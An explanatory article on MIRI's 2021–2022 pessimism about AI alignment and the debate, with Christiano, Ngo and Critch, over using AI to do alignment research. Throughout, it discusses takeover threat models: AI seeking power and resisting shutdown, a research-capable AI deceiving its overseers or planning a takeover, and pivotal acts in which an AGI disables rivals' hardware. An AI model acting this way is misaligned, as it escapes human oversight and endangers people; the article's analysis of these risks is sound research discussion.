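# MIRI's 2021–2022 pessimism and the debate over using AI to solve alignment

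## MIRI, the alignment problem and the idea of having AI help solve it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small research non-profit, long based in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger from AI systems more capable than people. In November 2021 and April 2022 it published two texts, both mainly by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, that described humanity as very unlikely to survive the arrival of such systems. In the same months MIRI's leaders rejected many other researchers' hope that AI could do much of the work of making AI safe.

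If MIRI rejected AI help because it thought survival was unlikely, a less pessimistic reader has little reason to share that rejection. But the rejection may instead be one of the premises behind MIRI's low estimate of survival, in which case evidence that AI systems can do sound safety research ought to raise the estimate.

### The alignment problem

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction from 2025, describes it as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, even when it is much more capable than they are. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, uses a narrower definition. In December 2021 he told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that he meant an AI that is "trying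 to do what you want it to do". Such a system could still make mistakes, as a well-meaning employee does.

The problem starts with how developers make these systems, because nobody writes the goals in by hand. Instead, a procedure called gradient descent makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside a neural network to improve its score in training. The resulting network scores well, but its developers mostly cannot tell why. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, compared this with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but it produced people, who like ice cream and use birth control.

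According to this argument, a wrong goal is dangerous because almost any goal gives a capable planner reason to gather power and to stop people from switching it off, even without malice. A system with the goal of making paperclips will get further with more money, computers and influence, and so will one with the goal of proving theorems. Neither can make progress once it is switched off. Christiano imagined ten billion people living alongside a hundred billion AI systems that do nearly all the work, including military work. If people disliked the results, they might have no way to take the work back.

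### MIRI up to its 2020 admission

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. After looking into the matter, he decided he had been completely wrong. According to MIRI (2024), the organisation turned to alignment around 2003, spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people who cared about the risks of AI, and from 2013 concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of systems that are smaller than the world they reason about and have to reason about themselves as part of it.

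In 2017 MIRI added a more engineering-heavy programme, which Soares described the following year. He and his colleagues believed that an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align. They looked instead for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that could do the same general job as gradient descent while letting people see what was going on inside. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and kept the results private by default. They most valued "deconfusion", by which Soares meant reaching the point where one can think about a subject without constantly lapsing into nonsense, as mathematicians eventually did with infinity. He granted that the work would be of no practical interest to most outsiders, but he was hopeful about it, writing that "none of us expect this research to die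 soon".

Two years later MIRI was winding much of it down. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (Bourgon, 2020) quoted Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, as saying that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep putting their main effort into it. He did not know whether the fault lay in their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and he still saw some hope in the theory. They stopped partly because progress was too slow. Soares argued that alignment researchers work to a deadline, and that when a project is too slow to meet it, they do better to switch to one that might. Since MIRI had published little of the research, outsiders could hardly tell whether alignment had proved intractable or one team had made a bad bet.

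MIRI had other research to continue. Scott Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without fixing the boundary between the agent and the world in advance. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. These are conceptual tools, some distance from a plan for aligning an AGI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 lines of research, and others moved to new experiments. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, listed several possible futures for the organisation, including housing a mixture of approaches or committing to a wholly new one. Money does not seem to have been the problem. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020 and skipped its formal winter fundraiser, partly because it was between research plans. In a discussion of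 a fundraiser held years later (MIRI, 2025), one employee, speaking only personally, called the research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" but judged that it had produced essentially nothing.

Bourgon's update also bears on which judgment came first. Eleven months before the first of the two grim texts, he wrote that MIRI's research leaders were "quite pessimistic" about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from anyone, and that losing faith in their own programme, the approach they liked best, had not made the alternatives look better to them. This was the leaders' view, not necessarily a settled one across the whole staff. In the comments under MIRI's 2024 history, one participant noted that Soares, unlike Yudkowsky, had not flatly called alignment extremely difficult, and that some others at MIRI were much more optimistic than Soares.

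### Amplification, distillation and oversight

AI-assisted alignment is any plan in which AI systems do a large share of the research needed to align more capable AI systems. By 2021 its best-known advocate was Christiano. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), he hoped for research that would "help the future AI align the next AI". He compared this to breeding a docile, friendly creature slightly smarter than people, which then helps to breed one slightly smarter still. Christiano expected that after a few large steps like this, the systems would be so much better at the work than today's researchers that today's plans would be obsolete, so there is less need to solve every later step now.

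Christiano understood people at MIRI to suspect that things would go a little more wrong with each step. He did not see why they would, and he said the two sides had made little progress in explaining their views to each other. He guessed that failure to align AI made the future about 10 percent worse in expectation, a figure he called made up and expected to be lower than anyone's at MIRI. An interviewer suggested that his relative optimism came partly from the prospect of leaving the problem to smarter agents, human or not. Christiano agreed, but he also thought the problem itself might be easier than MIRI believed.

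His concrete proposal was iterated amplification and distillation. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from the problem that some tasks are too hard to score for ordinary training. Developers can train a system to win at Go because a computer can determine who won, and to label photographs because a person can check the labels. Nobody can score an economic policy or a city's transit system that way in reasonable time. If developers instead use something easy to measure, such as user satisfaction, they may reward the system for manipulating its users.

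The proposal gets around this by building hard judgments out of easier ones. Suppose a person has an hour to identify the largest risks in building from a hundred-page design document.

1. The person answers simple questions about single pages, and developers train a model to imitate those answers. The model now does quickly what the person could do in a few minutes.
2. The person takes the large question and splits it up: what could go wrong with the foundations, with the wiring, with the schedule? Each part goes to a separate copy of the model. The person reads the three replies and writes one combined answer. This is amplification, because the person and the copies together can answer questions that defeat either alone.
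3. Developers collect many questions along with the group's answers, and train a new model to produce the group's answer in one go, with no splitting. This is distillation.
4. Copies of the new model become the helpers for the next round, so each part can now be as hard as the whole question was before.

If Xₙ is the model after n rounds of training and H is the person, each round aims at

Xₙ₊₁ ≈ Amplify(H, Xₙ)

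where Amplify(H, Xₙ) means the person working with several copies of Xₙ. The growth is fast. With perfect imitation and three helpers each time, X₁ does the work of one person, X₂ of 1 + 3 = 4, X₃ of 1 + 3 × 4 = 13, and X₁₀ of 29,524. Beth Barnes, in an interview with Filan (2021), described the ideal behind this: the answer a person would give if they could put sub-questions to copies of themselves, who could put sub-questions to further copies, and so on down.

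The hope is that the model will learn human judgment along with the skill, because a person decides what to ask and how to weigh the replies. But distillation does not preserve how the person split up the question. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, the trained model may reach its answers in a totally different way from the person, and matching the person's answers on the training questions does not settle how it will behave elsewhere. MIRI raised a similar objection, which Christiano summed up in 2019 as the question of why such an agent would be aligned at all. In a 2018 critique on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky had already called the scheme's difficulties "quite severe" and complained that he could find no single way of filling in the details that made the whole scheme work.

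There was little experimental evidence either way. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program standing in for the person. Their models learned almost as fast as models trained directly on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. So the loop can run without anyone supplying the answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments could not show whether people can split up a messy real problem, let alone an alignment problem.

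By the end of 2020 there were a few such plans. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) included one that adds regular inspection to amplification, so that the person examines the model, with the model's own help, as the training target changes. Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI, and Bourgon's update, which records the leadership's pessimism, also lists an essay in which he argued that imitating the amplified group is a sound target to train towards. Whether a model trained on that target would adopt it is a further problem, but the essay shows that MIRI's researchers did not all dismiss this line of work.

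Methods of this kind are called scalable oversight. They use AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. Debate is a related method in which AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a human judge. In AI-assisted alignment, researchers would need scalable oversight both to train a trustworthy helper and to check the alignment research it produces.

### How much help

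People who argue about AI-assisted alignment often have different amounts of AI help in mind. LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, has a reference page called *AI-Assisted Alignment* whose definition covers everything from "weak tool AI" to an AGI doing original research.

In the more modest proposals, AI is a tool that searches the literature, writes code for experiments or looks for gaps in a proof, while human researchers choose the questions and read the results. A bad output may waste a few hours of a researcher's time.

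In a stronger version of the idea, AI speeds up research many times over. Joe Carlsmith defines the AI this would require in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He calls it an "alignment MVP" ("minimum viable product"), a term adapted from the researcher Jan Leike, and means AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People may still supervise it. Carlsmith argues that such a system is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build this, and he suspects it is much easier. He allows that people may not be clever enough to build either.

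AI could also take over the research. Carlsmith calls this "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the work safe or sound. In 2019, Christiano hoped for something like this in the long run. He wanted to leave "future people", by which he mostly meant AIs, in a situation roughly as good as the present one, and to let them handle what came next.

An argument against one of these uses of AI may not apply to another. If nobody can check the AI's work, that is a serious problem for handing off alignment research but hardly affects a literature-search tool. If the problem is lack of time, the tool would help little, because saving researchers a few hours a week will not let a field that is decades behind catch up.

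### The texts in order

- September 2021: Yudkowsky sets out his outlook in a group chat, then begins a longer series of online conversations, which MIRI (2021) later indexed by date. Soares moderates the opening one, between Ngo and Yudkowsky; Christiano and others join later, and the last chats run into November.
- November 2021 to March 2022: MIRI publishes the logs almost unedited. The final one, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), appears on 2 March.
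- April 2022: Yudkowsky posts his rule for acting under long odds.
- June 2022: Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists the obstacles he sees. He does not call alignment impossible, given a hundred years and unlimited retries.
- August 2022: OpenAI publishes a plan that relies on AI to do alignment research.
- December 2022: MIRI issues a public challenge to organisations building AGI.

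## The November 2021 discussion and the claim that time would run out

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky opened an online chat room and invited a group of people to question him about AGI. The invitees' messages were anonymous, even to him and MIRI. He asked people to write what they actually thought, not what somebody else might think. MIRI published the log on 11 November 2021 as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, lightly edited and with some passages cut. One guest, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, agreed to be named.

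The first of the two grim texts is therefore a question-and-answer session, with the arguments in whatever order people happened to ask. Yudkowsky gives no probability of survival in it. An early question was how he would reassign alignment researchers if he could dictate what they worked on. He answered that he didn't know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out "through hard work alone". What remained was to hope for a miracle, by which he meant some fact that violated his model of the situation, and to be ready to use it. (He called this trying to die "with more dignity", a phrase he turned into a rule the following April.)

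Yudkowsky thought most of the field's work was fake, pointless or predictable. He said Christiano at least had foundational ideas, though he thought they were all wrong, and that with ten more people like Christiano "something might go right". He expected Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, to get "far too little done far too late". One invitee protested that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that he probably valued small problems no less, but suspected that the invitee expected AGI later and thought alignment was easier.

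Another invitee asked whether the main obstacle was technical or social. Yudkowsky said it was technical, because even if a handful of projects cooperated well, they could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". The invitee remarked that this sounded like a failure of coordination, since humanity could in principle agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he had not been considering a humanity with a telepathic hivemind, and that given any coordination he found plausible, the problem was technical. Someone who thinks governments could extend the delay from two years to twenty would call the same situation mostly political.

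Critch, an AI safety researcher, reminded Yudkowsky that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible will not try it. Yudkowsky included the warning in a preface to the log. He added that some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to him like people who would rather coordinate than destroy the world. His pessimism was about what would happen once the technology spread beyond them.

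### The window

Yudkowsky's scenario starts from the day somebody has AGI, so the argument that time would run out does not depend much on when AGI arrives. The chat hardly discussed arrival dates, so MIRI put a passage at the top in which Soares gave AGI about an 85 percent chance of arriving by 2070 and said he would not be shocked if it came within two years.

1. One organisation, probably DeepMind, builds an AGI that gets stronger when its owners add computing power. They cannot yet align it well enough to run it at full strength.
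2. The technology spreads. Spies steal the code, or a rival works out the rest from published papers. A second organisation has AGI within about a year. Within two years Facebook's AI laboratory, several intelligence agencies and home hobbyists are getting it too.
3. Some of the new owners hold back, as Yudkowsky could imagine Anthropic doing. Eventually one of them turns the system up, for profit, out of curiosity or for fear of losing a race, and everyone dies.
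4. Aligning the system takes longer than all this. While there are still only a few owners, then, they have to use an AGI to stop everyone else.

Yudkowsky calls the action in step 4 a pivotal act, meaning one large action that uses an AGI to prevent anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. The window is the 3 months to 2 years available for this act.

Step 3 can hold even if most owners are cautious. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner has a 90 percent chance of holding back, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them hold back is then 81 percent with two owners, 59 percent with five and 12 percent with twenty. Real owners' choices would not be independent, because a treaty or a frightening accident could restrain them all at once. Yudkowsky answers, in MIRI's edited copy of *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of obstacles, that joint restraint only postpones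 the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide.

Yudkowsky did not derive either end of the window, but in the chat he connected both with secrecy. If companies keep publishing until it is obvious that a system will become AGI, nearly all the ingredients are already public and the next group needs perhaps three more months. He allowed two years for a leader who keeps the technology from spreading. The length of the window therefore depends partly on the laboratories, which is why he spent so much of the chat on publishing. Researchers earn status and salaries by publishing, and each paper uses up some of the time left, which he described as a common resource. He wanted DeepMind to let staff work in sealed-off groups, publish nothing and still get promoted. In the June 2022 list he also used six months, one year and three years, so the figures are best read as rough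 estimates.

### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", meaning the processors that train and run AI systems. He does not propose doing it, because nanomachines would have to find every chip in a complicated open world, which would make the AGI directing them needlessly hard to align. He wrote that every real option he knew of lay outside what people can respectably propose in public, so he used this example instead, which slightly overstates the power required. He also uses it to test other people's proposals by asking how they would help align a system strong enough to shut down all the GPUs in the world, and he thinks many clever-sounding proposals fail this test.

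Yudkowsky sets out the reasoning in entries 4 to 7 of his June 2022 list. In entry 4 he gives a deadline of two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, because by then five other actors will be able to as well. In entry 5 he argues that building a system weak enough to be safe does not help, because somebody else will build a strong one. His example is a sponge, which is very safe but would not stop Facebook's laboratory from destroying the world six months later. In entry 6 he calls for a pivotal act while few actors have AGI.

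Entry 7 matters most for AI-assisted alignment. In it, Yudkowsky denies that any act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be pivotal. If people could already stop every rival project, they would not need to wait for AI, but they cannot, because their rivals are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. The AI would therefore have to do something its owners could not have worked out, and he holds that no system able to do that is harmless merely because it is weak.

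That inference leaves out the possibility that people may fail at a task because it would take a thousand good researchers thirty years, rather than because nobody is clever enough. Thousands of copies of an AI that reasons no better than a good researcher could finish such a task. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and the advocates of AI help is about whether alignment is this kind of task, and one of the invitees had already made a similar point to him in the chat.

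### The proposal to use AI only on checkable tasks

The invitee described an unfinished idea for gaining time. Developers would use AI only on well-specified problems, limit the actions it could take, and reward an action only when the people giving feedback understood why it was good. They would reject anything strange, even if it seemed to work. The invitee granted that this would not extend to superintelligence, but thought it might give people time to study early AGIs before those systems became lethal. The invitee asked for "devastating critiques" of the idea.

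Yudkowsky said that there are plenty of safe things to do with AIs too weak to fool anyone, such as generating pictures of cats, but that none of them "is powerful enough to save the world". An AGI that designs complete nanosystems (machines built atom by atom) would be powerful enough. But people cannot tell by looking whether a DNA sequence or a long string of instructions to a nanofactory is safe, so they would have to align such a system by some means other than inspecting its output.

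After an exchange about whether AI could help people with the checking, the invitee changed the argument. The invitee imagined developers designing trustworthy nanosystems "the hard way", as they would if AI had never existed, and using AI only to speed up the steps they already knew how to check. More and more steps would become checkable as the work went on. The invitee asked whether designing nanosystems really needs a superintelligence.

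Yudkowsky replied mainly that time would run out. He said China would end the world using code stolen from DeepMind, which had done things the easy way, "50 years of natural R&D time" before the careful approach was ready. He compared that approach to strapping mechanical aids to a horse instead of building a car. He also raised the familiar objection to distillation, that the fast model may not be faithful to the slow process.

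Omohundro got a similar response. He wanted laboratories to deploy only systems whose safe behaviour they had proved mathematically, beginning with narrow uses such as compiling programs and designing proteins. He thought many socially important uses of AI would need nothing more dangerous. Yudkowsky asked whether Omohundro was picturing AGI in 70 years, built on entirely different principles. He said that one can prove bounds on the rounding errors in a neural network's arithmetic, but that rounding errors were not what would kill people.

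These replies combine lack of time with lack of power. Yudkowsky only has to show that careful, checkable research would finish after somebody else carelessly builds AGI, not that it could never succeed.

### How much faster the research would have to go

His remark allows a rough calculation that he did not make himself. Let R be the number of years the research would take at ordinary human speed, and W the length of the window in years. The research then has to run S times faster than normal, where

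S = R / W

With R = 50 and a two-year window, S is 25. With a three-month window, S is 200. This is an illustration only. Yudkowsky's 50 years referred to reaching trustworthy nanosystem designs by the slow route, not to alignment research in general, and he gave no basis for the number. The answer moves a great deal with both inputs:

| Research needed at human speed | 3-month window | 1-year window | 2-year window | 5-year window |
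|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20 times | 5 times | 2.5 times | none |
| 10 years | 40 times | 10 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| 50 years | 200 times | 50 times | 25 times | 10 times |
| 100 years | 400 times | 100 times | 50 times | 20 times |

If alignment needs ten years of work and the leading AI developer has two years to do it, research would have to go five times faster, which is not outlandish. Yudkowsky's figures would require research unlike anything people have seen.

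Some of the work may stay at human speed, for instance while an experiment runs or a person decides what to try next, which would make the requirement harder to meet. If 4 percent of the work stays slow, the whole can never go 25 times faster, however quickly the AI does the other 96 percent. The leader's rivals may also have the same AI helpers. A rival who is two years behind at ordinary speed is only about a month behind if its research also runs 25 times faster. The leader's window then shrinks by the same factor as the alignment work speeds up, so the leader gains nothing. AI help lets the leader finish in time only if it speeds up alignment more than it speeds up rivals, or if the leader keeps the best helpers to itself.

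A third complication, which favours AI help, is that research done before the first AGI also counts, and weaker AI can speed it up. Suppose that before the window opens, researchers work for five years at twice normal speed and then three years at five times normal speed. They will have done 10 + 15 = 25 of the 50 years' worth of research needed. The required speed-up then falls from 25 to 12.5 for a two-year window and from 200 to 100 for a three-month window. How much this helps depends on how long AI is useful but not yet catastrophic.

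### Whether survival needs a single decisive act

Christiano's reply depends on those earlier years. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted much of the pessimistic view. He thought that dangerous AI might come soon, that the world might respond badly, and that AI would more likely take years than decades to go from having a large impact to transforming the world, with a real chance of it taking only months. But he called the idea of a pivotal act misguided.

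In his view, aligned AI systems can lower the risk in several ordinary ways, none of which has to be decisive on its own. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy", his term for the unclaimed opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. He expected AI to make small contributions by generating ideas and finding flaws in them well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could do that, he thought, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He granted that this does not eliminate the problem.

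An example with invented numbers shows how small reductions in risk could add up. If the world runs a 20 percent risk of catastrophe every year, it has an 11 percent chance of lasting ten years. If each year's work cuts the next year's risk by a third, the chance rises to 53 percent without any decisive moment. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the yearly risk rises instead, because more people own the technology each year. The dispute is therefore partly about whether many fairly capable aligned systems could stop a single badly made one from killing everyone.

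Christiano also objected on political grounds that an AI company with enough power to restrict the world's computers could dictate anything else it liked, and that existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought an ordinary policy success was unlikely, but still put its odds well above those Yudkowsky gave for survival. He originally wrote in the post that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it needed superhuman understanding of much of the world, but he later decided that this went too far and retracted the part about alignment.

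Two months earlier, Critch (2022) had criticized the plan itself in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. He accepted that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denied that the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. He argued that long before a company has AGI, it will have surprising abilities to show influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. He thought humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, but that AGI companies should not be the ones planning to do so.

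Much of Critch's case is that the intention does harm even if nobody carries it out. A company planning to shut down its competitors by force will struggle to hire people, cooperate with its neighbours and keep its own staff's trust. Competitors who hear of the plan will race harder and may fear for their physical safety. Critch said he had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated such acts. In a June follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he suggested that many people and institutions could bring about the same change through many separate acts, which would require more coordination but carry less extreme risk.

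A commenter under the April post answered that believers in pivotal acts were not committing a fallacy. In the commenter's view, they picture a world in which most organisations don't care about the danger, and telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade it to act. The commenter seems right about where the disagreement lies. Critch agrees that somebody has to stop the unsafe projects, and he trusts institutions to respond to evidence. Yudkowsky trusts them much less, although even in the chat he imagined national security officials explaining to their foreign counterparts that running stolen AGI code is as bad as launching a nuclear war. Neither shows how institutions would respond, and Critch's objection mostly doesn't address entry 7, on the uselessness of weak AI.

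### The years of roughly human-level AI

By 2025 the criticism had become more specific. In *The Problem*, MIRI argued that AI was unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists, because adding computing power is much easier than growing a larger brain. Other AI safety researchers objected that this argument skipped the period they cared about most. If AIs about as good as people at software and research exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, they argued, everyone will see what is coming, and researchers can study those AIs for signs of misalignment and use them to work on alignment. One critic thought a three-year period like this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

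Yudkowsky said in the November 2021 discussion that simply scaling up had worked better than he expected, which made it more plausible that the world would spend "a while" at AGI levels below superintelligence. He added that it was not clear this would help.

In 2025 people on MIRI's side mostly answered that slower progress would not remove the problem. One employee conceded that a sentence about how quickly AI overtakes people was exaggerated, but thought the main points also held for slow progress and that a short introduction didn't need to discuss the distinction. Yudkowsky compared AI to a dragon that someone is raising in a city. Whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow, its owner eventually has to handle a dragon that can burn the city using lessons learned when it could not. He doubted that two more years would be enough for Anthropic. His critics replied that a method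 doesn't fail just because circumstances change, and that he had to say which differences would make it fail.

Under most assumptions, three months is too little time for AI help to succeed. But if there are several years of near-human AI, Yudkowsky needs a further argument that the helpers' work would be unsafe or unreliable, and his dragon is an argument of that kind.

### Speed-ups and catch-up in 2025 and 2026

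The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports the assessment's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the increase. If "most" means 60 percent, AI alone made progress about 1.6 times as fast.

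Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR warned that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away.

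Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities in an interview on 29 November 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term in a weaker sense than Mowshowitz, to mean that AI helps scientists design, train and debug the next models. Because he was describing his own laboratory, METR's estimate is the better guide to the size of the effect.

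AI's research skills are also uneven. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test in which AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 percent of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This early result, based on a comparison with a single paper, suggests that AI can help with coding well before it can run a whole research project. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the relevant skills of public models were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

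A speed-up of about 2 is far from 25. Even someone who thinks alignment needs only five years of work and expects a two-year window would need a speed-up of 2.5, which is above METR's central estimate but within its interval. All these figures concern capabilities, and none of the studies measured how much faster alignment research was going.

Yudkowsky's estimate of how quickly rivals catch up has held up well. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on an index that the research group Epoch AI maintains, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download, scored about the same in cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. That lag is well within his range of 3 months to 2 years, and catching up didn't require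 theft. None of these systems is the AGI of his scenario, and the last step could prove harder to copy. But if the gaps stay this small, a careful organisation may never be alone in front, which is equally bad for anyone planning a pivotal act and anyone hoping that the leader will pause to do alignment research.

The sudden leap has not happened so far. AI has played a growing part in AI research, and at Anthropic progress up to October 2026 was running at roughly double its earlier pace. Christiano's prediction that AI would get gradually better at improving itself, with no crucial threshold, fits this better than a jump at the point where AI starts to contribute. A jump could still come later, and a doubling of the pace within a year or so is fairly fast.

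These years are the head start in the calculation above, and it is small so far. If alignment research has been speeding up as much as capabilities research at Anthropic, two years at twice the normal pace amount to four of Yudkowsky's fifty years.

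## Whether an AI able to do alignment research would already be dangerous

Several years of near-human AI would help only if researchers could safely use that AI for alignment research. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this on 5 September 2021, in the first conversation of the series Soares moderated.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, first granted that aligning arbitrarily capable AI looked very hard. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky partly because he expected AIs to do most of the work at some point. Yudkowsky answered with his scenario in which somebody has to use an AGI for a pivotal act before the technology spreads. Ngo then suggested a pivotal act to discuss: "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can".

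Yudkowsky replied that this would take extreme levels of alignment, and that anyone who could do it should do an easier pivotal act first. If humanity survived at all, he hoped it would do so by using a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems, which he already considered lethally dangerous. Having AI solve alignment seemed worse to him, because the AI would have to "write AI code for us" and "model human psychology in tremendous detail".

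He did not explain the ranking, but his reasons are easy to infer. An AI that designs nanosystems needs to know a lot of chemistry but could in principle know nothing about people. An AI that does alignment research has to know how AI systems work, which would also help it improve itself or build a successor. It also has to know what people want and how they judge things, which would help it deceive them. Three days later Yudkowsky added that the plan was a "full-blown chicken-and-egg" problem, since an AI that people could trust to build an aligned AI would have to be aligned already.

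Ngo thought alignment research might be safer because it meant solving intellectual problems, not achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever the programmers call it. He thought the danger begins when a problem requires a powerful mind and belongs to a subject where deadly strategies are easy to find. He imagined that 98 percent of the first workable alignment method would be keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need. That is hard to do with an AI that does alignment research, because those topics are the subject of its research.

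### Why the useful ability and the dangerous one would arrive together

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had never had much luck explaining the next part, and that people probably needed homework exercises he didn't know how to write. But his answers on 5 and 8 September together form an argument.

He starts from the claim that hard problems need consequentialist planning, which means choosing actions by predicting their results and searching for those that reach a goal. Write x for a possible plan, f(x) for the result the planner expects from it, and S for a score of how good that result is. The planner searches for the x that gives the highest value of

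S(f(x))

The world is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated actions. A book of "if you see this, do that" rules could replace the search for those actions, but it would be unmanageably long. The search doesn't have to be conscious or happen in one place. It is hard to point to the part of a cat's brain that plans how to catch mice, but each failed hunt adjusts the brain a little, and the cat ends up able to catch mice from many starting positions.

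An AI would gain the ability to do alignment research through training, and Yudkowsky expects the ability that training produces to be general. He compares this to a system that has learned to drive red cars. It can also drive blue ones, because almost nothing it learned about driving depends on the paint. Developers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't make it unable to drive them just by leaving blue cars out of the training. A hard problem contains many smaller problems, and he thinks training will usually find patterns that help with all of them before it finds a separate trick for each. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, and the abilities that resulted were general enough for their descendants to build nuclear power plants.

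The last step in the argument is that a strong search is dangerous whether or not the system "wants" anything in a human sense. Yudkowsky asked people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that produces whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. It has no mind, but some of its outputs would kill its operators if that led to more paperclips. Ngo suggested a planner that only solves hypothetical problems and writes down the answers. Yudkowsky granted that this could be somewhat safer. But giving that planner the real world as its hypothetical would make it dangerous without changing anything inside it.

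Yudkowsky argued that an AI good enough at planning to make a breakthrough in alignment would, by default, also be good enough to plan a takeover. He insisted on "by default". When Ngo wrote in a summary that it would be very hard to confine the search, Yudkowsky changed this to "I don't currently see how to". He thought a textbook from a hundred years in the future would contain simple methods that worked, but he doubted that anyone would find them before easier techniques destroyed the world.

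The red-car comparison is about ability, however, and a driver who can drive blue cars may never do so. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the AI's goals turning out wrong in a way that leads it to use the dangerous ability, which he believed would happen. He told Ngo that when people optimise hard for one thing, they get a system that pursues things that were correlated with it in training, as happened when evolution optimised for passing on genes.

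### Ngo's case for systems that understand much but pursue little

Ngo agreed that a strong enough planner would be dangerous, but he thought AI well below that level could help to solve alignment. He used "agency" to mean, roughly, having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. He expected AI to become strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at narrower work such as alignment research, before it became strongly superhuman at seeking power.

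Ngo pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He thought people were a misleading guide to AI because evolution had trained them in harsh surroundings and in societies that rewarded power-seeking. Each person also has to relearn what their parents knew, because genes carry so little of it, and this favours general learners. Developers can train a network on science without any of these pressures. Ngo therefore argued that it should be much easier to build an AI as good as Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world.

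Yudkowsky accepted much of this, including the point about genes. He agreed that the conclusion was true in a broad sense, but said that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how far apart they are. Ngo replied that people can also make the opposite mistake, lumping abilities together because they don't know the separate mechanisms. Yudkowsky thought that an AGI at the level of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, and he was more worried about AGI at the level of Einstein.

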